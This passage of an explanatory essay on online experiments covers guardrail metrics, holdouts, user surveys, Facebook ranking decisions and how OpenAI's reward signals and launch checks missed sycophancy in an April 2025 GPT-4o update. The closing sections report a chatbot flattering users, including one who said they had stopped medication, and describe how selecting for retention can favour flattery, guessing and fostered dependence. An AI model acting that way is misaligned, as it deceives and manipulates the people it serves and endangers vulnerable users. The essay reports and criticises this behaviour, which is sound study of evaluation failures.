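| Guardrail | α | 1 − β* |
| Deterioration or quality | α₋/(S + G + D + Q) | Not set |

Here β* = (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1)). With five guardrails (G = 5), β = 20% and α₋ = 1%, each success and guardrail test needs a power of 96.8%. A guardrail test needs about twice as many users to reach that power as to reach 80%.

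Schultzberg and colleagues checked the method in 100,000 simulated experiments with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. A change that improved every success metric and harmed no guardrail met the rule 26% of the time without the corrections and 86% of the time with them. The difference is smaller when metrics move together, as many do in practice.

The method also requires more users for every guardrail added. Schultzberg and colleagues say that experimenters hesitate to include metrics that would require a much larger test. Noisy metrics such as retention require the most users, so teams have a reason to leave out some of the metrics most worth protecting.

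It is hard to tell how much harm the rule prevents. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) attributes the rollbacks to guardrails that detected regressions. But according to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, the 42% also includes experiments in which the success metric failed to improve. Both pages promote the platform that Spotify sells to other companies. Spotify also lets teams ship a change that worsens a guardrail if they judge the gain worth it.

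### When other teams get to object

At Airbnb, guardrails determine which experiments other teams need to look at. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), an article based on an account by the company's data scientist Tatiana Xifara, explains that a team can improve its own numbers while hurting another team's. Airbnb escalates an experiment if it fails any of three rules:

- The impact rule requires that a protected metric not fall by more than a threshold t.
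- The power rule requires the standard error to be less than a set fraction of t, such as 0.8t, so that a team can't pass by running a tiny test.
- The significance rule applies to especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, and catches any statistically significant fall, however small.

Suppose t is 1% and the standard error is just under 0.8%. Under the impact rule, Airbnb would flag about 11% of changes that have no effect on the metric and miss about 11% of changes that lower it by 2%. A change that lowers it by exactly 1% would pass half the time. A non-inferiority test with a 1% margin would be much stricter, because a change would need a measured rise of about 0.3% to pass.

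A looser rule makes sense when failing it leads to a discussion. The affected teams and other stakeholders review about 25 flagged experiments a month, and roughly five of these are stopped. The other 20 presumably include false alarms and real losses that the reviewers accepted. The figures don't include harmful changes that the system never flagged.

People can also recognize when a guardrail is misleading. When MSN tested opening links in a new browser tab, the home page's average loading time rose by 8.3%. The page was no slower, but readers had stopped using the back button, so the average no longer included many fast reloads from the browser's stored copy. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run experiments on recommender systems. The system blocks changes that do severe damage and refers moderate cases to people for judgment.

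Airbnb can also raise t for experiments that cover a smaller share of users, so that they finish in a similar time. However, if the change later reaches everyone, the looser threshold could let through a larger loss.

### Harms that nobody measures

All these rules work only if someone has listed the right metrics. StubHub's decision to show fees only at checkout would have passed guardrails on revenue, purchases and retention. A ChatGPT update that flattered users also did well in OpenAI's A/B tests in 2025.

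Companies can at least keep a team from ignoring harms that other teams already measure. Spotify requires every experiment to include shared guardrails, such as app stability and core engagement, along with others specific to the part of the app being changed. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on its mobile home screen. Spotify attaches the required guardrails to the screen, so no team can leave them out by accident.

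When no team measures a harm, evidence of it has to come from elsewhere. Spotify suggests tracking how often users contact customer support or uninstall the app, though this misses people who put up with a worse product. At StubHub, measuring the gap between the first price a visitor saw and the final price would have revealed the problem immediately, but the company would first have had to decide that such a gap was a harm.

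Companies can lose track of guardrail results even when they measure them. *AutoLR* (2026) examines a system for automating recommender research and finds usable guardrail records for only part of the system's archive. The paper sensibly doesn't count a missing record as a pass.

### Harms hidden in an average

If a change makes 2% of users cut their use by 10%, average use falls by only 0.2%. In late October 2025, Atlassian began rolling out a change to Jira, its project-tracking software, that made two operations much slower for some customers. The slowdown barely appeared in the overall figures, according to Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud*. Atlassian caught the slowdown because it also monitors customers individually, and the alert came from 20 of its largest customers.

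An average can hide a change's failure to meet its goal. Microsoft tested a new advertising system on Bing that was meant to keep the number of ads per page steady. Revenue rose by 2.3%, and the average number of ads per page fell by 0.6%. But the number rose by 0.3% on the first page of results people saw and fell by 2.3% on pages that reloaded when they pressed the back button. Because the first pages matter more, Microsoft decided that the change had not met its goal.

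LinkedIn looks for uneven effects without choosing the groups in advance. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how it calculates a measure of inequality, the Atkinson index, for both groups in every experiment:

A = 1 − (mean of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / (mean of x)

Here x is a user's activity, such as their number of sessions, and ε measures how much the company dislikes inequality. The index is 0 when everyone is equally active. To set ε, LinkedIn can ask managers how many sessions they would give up for a more even distribution.

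Suppose ten people each visit a site once a day, and a change doubles the daily total to 20 visits. If everyone now visits twice a day, the index A stays at 0. If four people instead average 4.4 visits a day and the other six average 0.4, the total is still 20, but with ε = 0.5, A rises to 0.26. A manager who uses that ε would value these 20 visits the same as about 15 evenly distributed ones.

Each month, a LinkedIn team selects the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and meets their owners to ask whether the effects were intentional. Often they were unintentional. One team promoted a feature without hurting the rest of the site on average, but inequality in engagement increased, and LinkedIn eventually canceled the feature.

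The index measures inequality, which isn't the same as harm. Grouping notifications for very active members reduced inequality because it mostly affected the most active people. A bug that drove them away could therefore look like an improvement. Monitoring individual customers, as Atlassian does, avoids this weakness.

Checking many groups creates false alarms, however, and using a stricter cutoff to reduce them makes it harder to detect real harm to a small group. Users can also move between groups during a test. In one Bing experiment, average visits rose significantly both among people who saw extra links in their results and among people who didn't, yet the overall average didn't change. The new ranking had shifted some users from the first group to the second. They were less active than the people in the group they left and more active than the people in the group they joined, so both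 averages went up. Analysts can avoid this by grouping users by something the change can't affect, such as their country.

### Margins chosen by the team that wants to ship

A guardrail with a wider margin is easier to pass and needs fewer users to test. If a metric's standard deviation equals its mean, a test with a 1% margin needs about 124,000 users per group to give a harmless change an 80% chance of passing. A 0.2% margin requires 25 times as many, about 3.1 million. At Spotify, the experimenter can choose the margin and usually wants the change to succeed.

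Drug researchers face the same temptation when they test whether a new treatment is about as good as an existing one. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that they may set wide margins to save the time and cost of a large trial. Regulators therefore ask them to use the narrower of two margins. The first preserves part of the old drug's benefit, typically at least half, and the second is the smallest difference that matters to patients. A product team could adapt the second margin by asking how much slower an app can get before users notice.

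Alcain and colleagues would give the decision to a central board, which would state how much expected loss the company will accept in return for faster engineering. The board would also have to say how losses on different metrics compare, unless it judged each launch by its worst loss. Spotify's deterioration tests are another safeguard because they don't depend on the margin, but they only work if the experiment is large enough to detect the harm. Rydberg advises teams to define their guardrails before an experiment begins, since people who have seen the results will find ways to explain away a bad result.

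### Losses that add up

Even a well-chosen margin limits the loss from only one launch. If 50 launches each reduce a guarded quantity by 0.2%, it falls by about 9.5% in total (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). All 50 could pass a guardrail with a 1% margin, because each test compares the new version with a product that already includes the earlier losses.

Medical researchers call this biocreep. Drug B may be slightly worse than A, C slightly worse than B, and D slightly worse than C, so that D is clearly worse than A even though every trial succeeded. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends comparing each new drug with the same high-quality standard.

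A company can't solve this just by tightening its margins. To limit the total loss from 50 launches to 1%, it would need a margin of about 0.02% per launch. For the metric in the earlier example, testing to that margin would take more than 300 million users per group. Computer performance is easier to protect, because engineers can test software on isolated machines. Wang describes systems at Meta that detect slowdowns as small as 0.005%. Meta looks for such small losses partly because they can add up across its servers.

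Adding up the estimated effects of past launches is more practical. Spotify gives the example of 40 launches that each appear to add 2 milliseconds to loading time. Each effect may be insignificant alone, but together they suggest a delay of 80 milliseconds, which is worth investigating. Spotify also recommends alerts for when a guardrail's running average crosses a company-wide limit.

Adding up these losses tends to understate the damage because the total includes only changes that passed, just as adding up a year's wins overstates the gain. Suppose every change actually lowers a guardrail metric by 0.2%, each test has a standard error of 0.2%, and the company blocks any change that shows a significant fall. The estimated losses from 50 launches that pass would add up to about 5.6%, although the true losses add up to 10%. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse and suggest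 shrinking the estimates, as with measured gains. A holdout avoids the bias because its users still have the product as it was before the launches.

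## Long-running holdouts and user surveys

A holdout is often 1 to 5 percent of users, chosen at random. Over several months, users have time to form habits, get bored or leave, so the holdout's result can contradict the two-week test that led the company to launch the change. Survey results can contradict that test sooner, because users report what they thought of the things they clicked on.

### Holding back one change or many

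Some holdouts cover a single feature. *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from Statsig, which sells experimentation software, describes a Facebook feature that invited people watching a game stream to join the streamer's community. After four weeks, more people had joined communities, but the business metrics hadn't moved. The team believed in the feature and shipped it with a small holdout. Four months later, the comparison showed a double-digit increase in the main metrics.

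A cumulative holdout keeps everything a team ships in a given period from a group of users. Most product teams on Facebook's main app set one up every six months, according to Statsig. At the end, they measure the total effect of their launches, then release the group and pick a new one. If ten features each appear to raise a shop's revenue by 2%, the holdout may show a combined gain of only 12%, because luck inflated some of the estimates and some features take sales from others. But it can't show which of the ten did harm, and the gains from nine good features can mask the loss from a bad one.

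The comparison group also has to be chosen carefully, because most users are taking part in new tests, including tests of bad ideas. In *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, Goetz-Weiss and Cai recommend a second small group that takes part in no tests and receives only the changes that won. The difference between this group and the holdout is the effect of the winning changes alone.

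A company that didn't plan a holdout in advance can run a backtest, which takes a launched change away from a few users. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes one as the last of four experiments on the same change, run to check the launch decision after a long time. Statsig thinks backtests work best for changes users can't see, because people notice when a feature disappears.

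Some platforms keep some users off personalized ranking. Twitter began keeping a group on a chronological feed in 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper that found this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Early and late results in such tests can agree in direction. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a separate test in 2020, time spent was down by an average of 20% over three months.

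### What a holdout costs

A smaller holdout withholds changes from fewer users but estimates their effect less precisely. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), a paper on how LinkedIn rolls out changes, notes that the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users in one of the two groups. The standard error with a 1% holdout is therefore about five times as large as with an even split. For a site with 100 million users and a metric whose standard deviation equals its mean, a 1% holdout has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28%. With 1 million users, the difference would have to be 2.8% for the same chance of detection, which is more than most launches achieve.

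Engineers also have to keep the old version working. If it breaks unnoticed, the company compares its new product with a faulty one and may not find out for six months. Users in the holdout miss improvements and wonder why their friends have features they don't. Facebook keeps some people free of ads for a long time to measure how ads affect engagement, and Statsig counts this among Facebook's most expensive holdouts. Instagram made its ads holdout large because it showed few ads at first and the effects were small. As the ad business grew, the holdout became far too expensive, and shrinking it took months of risky work.

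Long holdouts became popular at LinkedIn, but most ended "without any learning". Xu and colleagues recommend them only when a team has a clear question to answer.

Long tests can also mislead. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns about unstable cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a browser. Someone who deletes their cookies looks like a new user and may end up in the other group, which makes the difference between the groups harder to measure.

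They also warn about survivorship bias. Suppose half of a site's users visit ten times a month and the other half twice, for an average of 6 visits. A bad change drives away half of the light users. The average among those who remain rises to 7.3, even though total visits fall by 8%. An analyst can avoid this mistake by counting everyone originally assigned to the group and recording zero visits for those who left. The average is then 5.5.

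When a holdout withholds a protection, its users bear some of the harm. Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, a policy page updated in March 2026, explains that the company leaves a small sample of rule-breaking content online for up to seven days to measure what enforcement achieves. It never delays enforcement for severe violations, such as child exploitation. A week is long enough to count the views that enforcement prevents, but too short to find out whether people leave a site that has become unpleasant.

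### Four results that changed sign

In four published cases, the early result pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms from some users' ranking | After one month, activity is up, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, activity is down |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls at first | After a year, time spent is up |
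| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | By three months, watch time has recovered and is up |
| Bing switches some users to a worse ranker | For three days, sessions per user are slightly up | After almost two weeks, sessions are significantly down |

The group in the first row, which Facebook called its minimum integrity holdout, consisted of randomly chosen users whose ranking had fewer quality terms. A quality term raises or lowers a post's score according to some trait, such as whether it looks like clickbait. The terms against clickbait and "adsfarm" content made the biggest difference. In the first month, the quality terms appeared to reduce activity on Facebook, so that month's results alone gave the company a reason to drop them.

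Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and give no figure, so the eventual loss could be tiny or large. Facebook probably also kept changing its quality terms during those two years. If so, the holdout measured the effect of a changing set of protections. That measurement is still useful for deciding whether to have any protections at all.

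The notification filter ran for more than a year, but Sigerson and colleagues report only the direction of each effect. The YouTube figures come from Goodrow, quoted in a 2017 book. In both cases, a company is describing a decision that turned out well.

Bing's experiment is much better documented. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment that enrolled 2.2 million users for 47 days in early 2011 and deliberately gave about half of them an older ranker. When these users searched for "yahoo email", they saw Yahoo's home page first, followed by an eHow article and a Wikipedia page. On the first day, they typed 3.66 distinct queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the other group. By the end, they had been active on 0.3% fewer days.

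The early rise in sessions was too small to be statistically significant. The reversal is clearer among the roughly 5,000 users in each group who first typed one of about 450 badly affected queries after the third week. Those with the worse ranker typed more distinct queries than the comparison group for six or seven days, then fewer. Their daily sessions dropped by about 5% at first and by as much as 20% later. The share of their queries that just looked for a known site, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% to as high as 64%, which suggests they no longer trusted Bing with harder questions. The size of these effects is less certain, because the ranker may have influenced who typed the affected queries.

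A short test was enough to detect the damage, because the share of queries that led to a click followed by at least 30 seconds on the page fell immediately. Song and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a frequent user's sessions would rise or fall the next week. It did little better than chance using only the number of past sessions, but was right 72% of the time using clicks, session length and similar signals. Even so, they advise teams "not to celebrate too early" when a test starts well.

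### Ad blindness at Google

People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, an effect known as ad blindness. It is hard to measure in an ordinary holdout because one group both sees more ads today and has learned from months of seeing more ads. The effect of today's ads is much larger than the learned effect and varies with the season and other changes to the system.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google isolated the effect of user learning. After showing two groups of users different ads for several months, Google showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from their earlier experience.

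This method gives no answer until the test is over, so Google added another group that also sees the new ads but has different members each day. Until that day, these people have almost always seen the old ads. Comparing them with the people who see the new ads every day shows how much the daily viewers have learned so far.

Suppose that showing more ads immediately raises revenue by 6%, but users gradually become 8% less likely to click, with half of that decline in the first 30 days. Revenue is still up by 3.7% on day 14, but the gain disappears around day 53, and revenue eventually settles 2.5% below where it started (1.06 × 0.92 = 0.975). These numbers are invented, but Google found that users' willingness to click leveled off along a similar curve in studies of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads.

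In 2011, Google changed the formula that decides which ads appear, to include the long-run effect of showing an ad and give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked in Google's search ads group, report that this was good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figures.

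Google then used its long studies to build a model that predicts the learned effect from ad quality, and included its prediction in the decision metric for short tests. Each study took about three months, so the model had very little data to learn from. It also had trouble with changes to page design. But teams no longer had to wait three months to find out that a change would teach people to ignore ads.

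### Whether reversals are rare

Sigerson and colleagues suspect that published cases exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Effects often shrink without changing sign. At Pinterest, adding badges raised daily users by 7% soon after launch and by 2.5% in the long run. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

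Under that strict definition, Bing's worse ranker would not count as a reversal in sessions, because the early rise was never significant. Netflix's comparison of 200 tests also ended after 63 days, so it could not have detected a reversal that appeared only after two years, as Facebook's may have.

Companies usually stop tests that start badly, so they rarely find out whether an early loss would have turned into a gain. YouTube's demotion and Facebook's notification filter are known only because someone kept them running despite an early loss. A company may have abandoned many similar changes at two weeks, and it could not find them by analyzing its long tests.

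Even if reversals are rare overall, they could still matter a great deal for ranking. The workshop's participants recognized changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and all four cases in the table involve the quality or relevance of what people see. Two weeks is probably enough to test a change to the color of a button, but the evidence supports waiting at least three months after a change that removes clickbait before treating a small loss of watch time as permanent.

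Holdouts that measure only activity can show that clickbait eventually drives people away, but not that the people who stay are worse off.

### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

A company can ask a random sample of users about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict the answers from data about the user, the post and how the user reacted to it. The model can estimate how any user would answer about any post, and the estimate becomes another term in the ranking formula, alongside the probability of a like or a comment. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said they were using such surveys.

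Predictions of people's survey answers are crude. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. They can still help a feed that chooses among thousands of posts. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, the top tenth of posts by predicted answer would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations better than average. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding "worth your time" predictions to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

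Few people answer user surveys, and the company can't control which of the people it asks will respond. Suppose 80% of viewers liked a video, but only 2% of those who liked it answer the survey, compared with 6% of those who disliked it. Then 57% of the answers will be positive. A model trained on these answers will underrate the video unless the company corrects for the difference in response rates. The survey also misses people who have already left the platform.

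The wording of a question also affects the answers. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also choose a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The match made it easier to justify demoting such posts, but if the company chose the question for that match, it isn't independent evidence that the measures were right.

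What people say they want (their stated preference) often conflicts with what their behavior suggests (their revealed preference). Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. A click takes a second and may reflect curiosity or irritation, though people are arguably less honest in surveys, where it is easy to say they prefer serious news. In a 2022 experiment, Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds, which Twitter had ranked by predicted engagement. They were 0.18 standard deviations less keen to see more of the political posts.

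A long holdout can help settle a conflict between surveys and short-term behavior, because it also measures behavior, including whether users keep coming back over a year. Without the trashy videos, YouTube's viewers watched less at first, then more. This fits the view that people had been clicking on videos they didn't much value.

However, once a company ranks posts by predicted survey answers, the same survey is no longer an independent check on the ranking. Publishers can learn to write posts that sound worthwhile, and the model can favor posts whose survey ratings it overestimates. The company would need to keep some survey questions out of the ranking formula and use them only to test it.

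Survey questions about a whole platform could serve this purpose, but they rarely detect any difference. When Facebook compared its MSI ranking with a holdout in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with MSI. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with MSI and a group held back from it for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect on readers was probably very small. Facebook had justified MSI by its benefits for well-being, but this survey did not support that claim.

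Surveys work better when they ask narrower questions. Meta has regularly asked people whether they experienced bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In a 2020 Instagram experiment, recent product changes did not make bullying less common than in a holdout group, but users reported that it was less severe.

### The "bad for the world" experiment

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that some Facebook employees were alarmed in 2020 when surveyed users rated widely seen posts as worse for the world. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and demoted those posts in people's feeds, and a test showed that the model worked.

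In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often, which lowered sessions, a metric executives watched closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary of the experiments. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

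Applying a weaker demotion to more posts can remove far fewer views from the worst ones. Suppose 300 posts get 1,000 views each. Cutting the views of the worst 100 by 80% removes 80,000 views. Cutting the views of all 300 by 20% removes 60,000, but only 20,000 come from the worst 100.

Roose and colleagues give no percentages for either version, so nobody outside Facebook can judge how much protection it gave up or how many sessions it saved. They also don't report how long the tests ran. The drop in sessions may have been temporary, as at YouTube, where watch time recovered within three months. Facebook's own integrity holdout eventually supported this possibility too, though the two-year result may not have been available by then. Facebook could have checked by launching the weaker version and keeping the stronger one for 1% of users for a year, but Roose and colleagues don't mention any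 such test.

Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had never changed the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the team wrote in its summary that it tried a different approach because of the loss of sessions.

### When nobody has to act

Facebook had warning signs in both the survey and the session count, but only the fall in sessions was an obstacle to a launch. The team had to address that fall, but nobody had to explain why a model that succeeded at its purpose should be weakened.

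Facebook had faced similar warnings before. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes an internal presentation from 2016 that found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups and traced the groups' growth to Facebook's own algorithms. As the headline indicates, executives knew this but still rejected remedies that employees later proposed.

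Facebook's teams have to report the result of a cumulative holdout every six months. They use the result to set goals and review performance, so they read it mainly to claim credit for gains. Even with this requirement, a team whose goals don't include quality can report a rise in daily users and leave a fall in quality for someone else to notice.

Google's ad studies led to action partly because ad blindness threatened the revenue of the group that measured it. The people who found the problem could also change the decision metric, and they didn't have to persuade anyone to accept a loss to benefit users.

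Facebook did act against engagement in an emergency. Days after the November 2020 election, as false claims about the vote spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's secret quality scores for news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and partisan pages less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of protecting the platform, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, said Facebook would learn from them even if it reversed them.

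## User feedback as a training signal for chatbots

A chatbot company can ask users to rate any answer, whereas Facebook had to survey a sample of users to learn what they thought of individual posts. OpenAI collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and it can use them both to train the next version of the model and to decide whether to launch it. In April 2025, it did both with an update that it withdrew within days because the model flattered users too much.

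OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains and approves its updates, and why it missed sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The software developer Simon Willison compared the post to a good engineering report on an outage, except that the fault was in the product's personality.

### From reward signals to launch

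OpenAI takes a model already trained on large amounts of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's own answers with several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Someone has to choose how much weight each signal gets, as with Facebook's ranking formula.

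An update often bundles many small changes. Engineers test each one separately, combine them in a single model and then put that model through several checks:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk with the model and judge how it behaves.
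- Safety evaluations mostly test whether a malicious user could get the model to help with something harmful. They also cover questions about suicide and health.
- A small A/B test compares thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product.

For its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

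### How a thumbs-up can change the winner

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to put all their savings into a food truck. Answer A suggests renting a truck for a month first. Answer B calls the plan brilliant and tells them to trust their instincts. OpenAI's main reward signal, which judges quality, gives A 0.8 and B 0.6. Past ratings suggest that 50% of the people who rate A would click thumbs-up, and 90% of those who rate B. If the thumbs signal has weight w, an answer's total is

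score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × chance of a thumbs-up

| Weight on thumbs | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

B wins once the weight exceeds one third, although neither answer has changed and the main signal still prefers A.

Two added signals can together have the same effect even if neither would alone. Say OpenAI also adds a signal for using what ChatGPT remembers about the user, and this signal also scores B 0.4 higher than A. With only one of the new signals, at a weight of 0.2, A still scores 0.08 higher overall. With both at that weight, the main signal's weight falls to 0.6 and B scores 0.04 higher. Engineers who tested the two changes separately would have seen no problem.

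A narrow win can also change behavior a great deal. A common form of reinforcement learning penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. At the optimum,

odds of B over A = starting odds × exp((score of B − score of A) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.02, the model gives B instead of A about 2% of the time with one new signal and 88% of the time with both. The numbers are invented and OpenAI has not published its own formula, but its diagnosis of the April update has the same structure. The update changed how the company used feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

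A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI points out. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that something went right, because someone who asks for advice about a food truck, for example, won't know for months whether the advice was good. Paying people to judge answers doesn't fully solve this. Research published by Anthropic in 2023, and cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), tested models that imitate human preferences on 266 misconceptions. The models sometimes scored a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception higher than a correct one.

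### The GPT-4o update, day by day

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest account of the April launch. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for it. The first warning came in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Late that month, OpenAI released an update, which staff called GG, to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model.

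For the next update, engineers made many versions and picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these with some users. Four employees said that people preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It flattered people extravagantly and was too eager to keep a conversation going. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some testers found the model slightly off, but says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if people discussed the problem on Slack without raising it formally. But if the channel existed before the launch, the company had a more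 specific warning than the one OpenAI describes.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout of HH. |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes. Altman announces better "intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday and Sunday | Users complain of absurd flattery. By Sunday, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH, and late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. |
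| Monday, April 28 | Staff gather in a war room in San Francisco, and OpenAI starts to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday, April 29 | ChatGPT is back on the older version. |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation. |

When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth. Users chose which answers to post, and some were trying to provoke the model, so these examples don't show how often it behaved this way.

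OpenAI and its employees emphasized different causes of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, blamed a system message with unintended effects. The message may have made the problem worse, but OpenAI evidently didn't think changing it was enough, because it replaced the whole model the next day.

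The rollback undid only the latest update. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG, the version OpenAI had just restored. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding, so GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Such crises are why the choice of fallback version mattered, though these cases don't establish how many a less flattering model would have prevented.

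### What each check could stop

| Check | What it showed about HH | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behavior | Helped decide which candidates reached users |
| Safety evaluations | One of the best scores among the candidates | Could block, mostly over direct harm by malicious users |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | No published result | Mostly tracked progress and did not block launches directly |
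| Expert spot checks | The model felt slightly off | Advice that managers could overrule |
| Small A/B test | Users liked HH and returned more often | Supplied the main reason to launch |
| Sycophancy test | OpenAI had none in its launch process | None |

OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy before the launch is hard to excuse. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI was already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

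The A/B test also gave less independent support than it seemed to, because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as part of both HH's training and the comparison between versions. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training makes the model more flattering, which then raises its score in the test. Return visits were measured separately, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

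Averages could not show what happened to the most vulnerable users. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given sample of conversations. That would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but only about 70 people in an A/B test of 100,000. If the new version worsened the symptoms of all 70, the average rating would barely move, and some of them might rate it highly.

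A longer test might not have helped either. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that relying on user feedback had significantly increased daily active users, an effect one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. The people who complained in April were the company's most vocal users, and the average user may have continued to like HH. If OpenAI had run a holdout that measured only retention, the results could have favored keeping HH.

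That left the spot checks, which depended on people's judgment. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back a model with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Facebook managers faced a similar choice in 2020 and gave more weight to a fall in sessions than to evidence that a feed was better. OpenAI has not said who approved the launch, which is one of the questions Georgetown Law would like it to answer.

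### Selection without training

OpenAI could remove thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its training and still push ChatGPT toward keeping users at the expense of helping them. Any change to a language model affects many behaviors at once, including ones its engineers weren't trying to change. A new version may bring people back because it answers more questions correctly. It may also bring them back by agreeing with them, ending every answer with another question, guessing when it should admit ignorance so that they don't try a rival, or encouraging lonely people to treat it as a companion. An A/B test that measures retention doesn't distinguish between these causes, and improvements in helpfulness are usually harder to make. If the company keeps whichever version retains more people, ChatGPT can become more flattering without anyone intending it.

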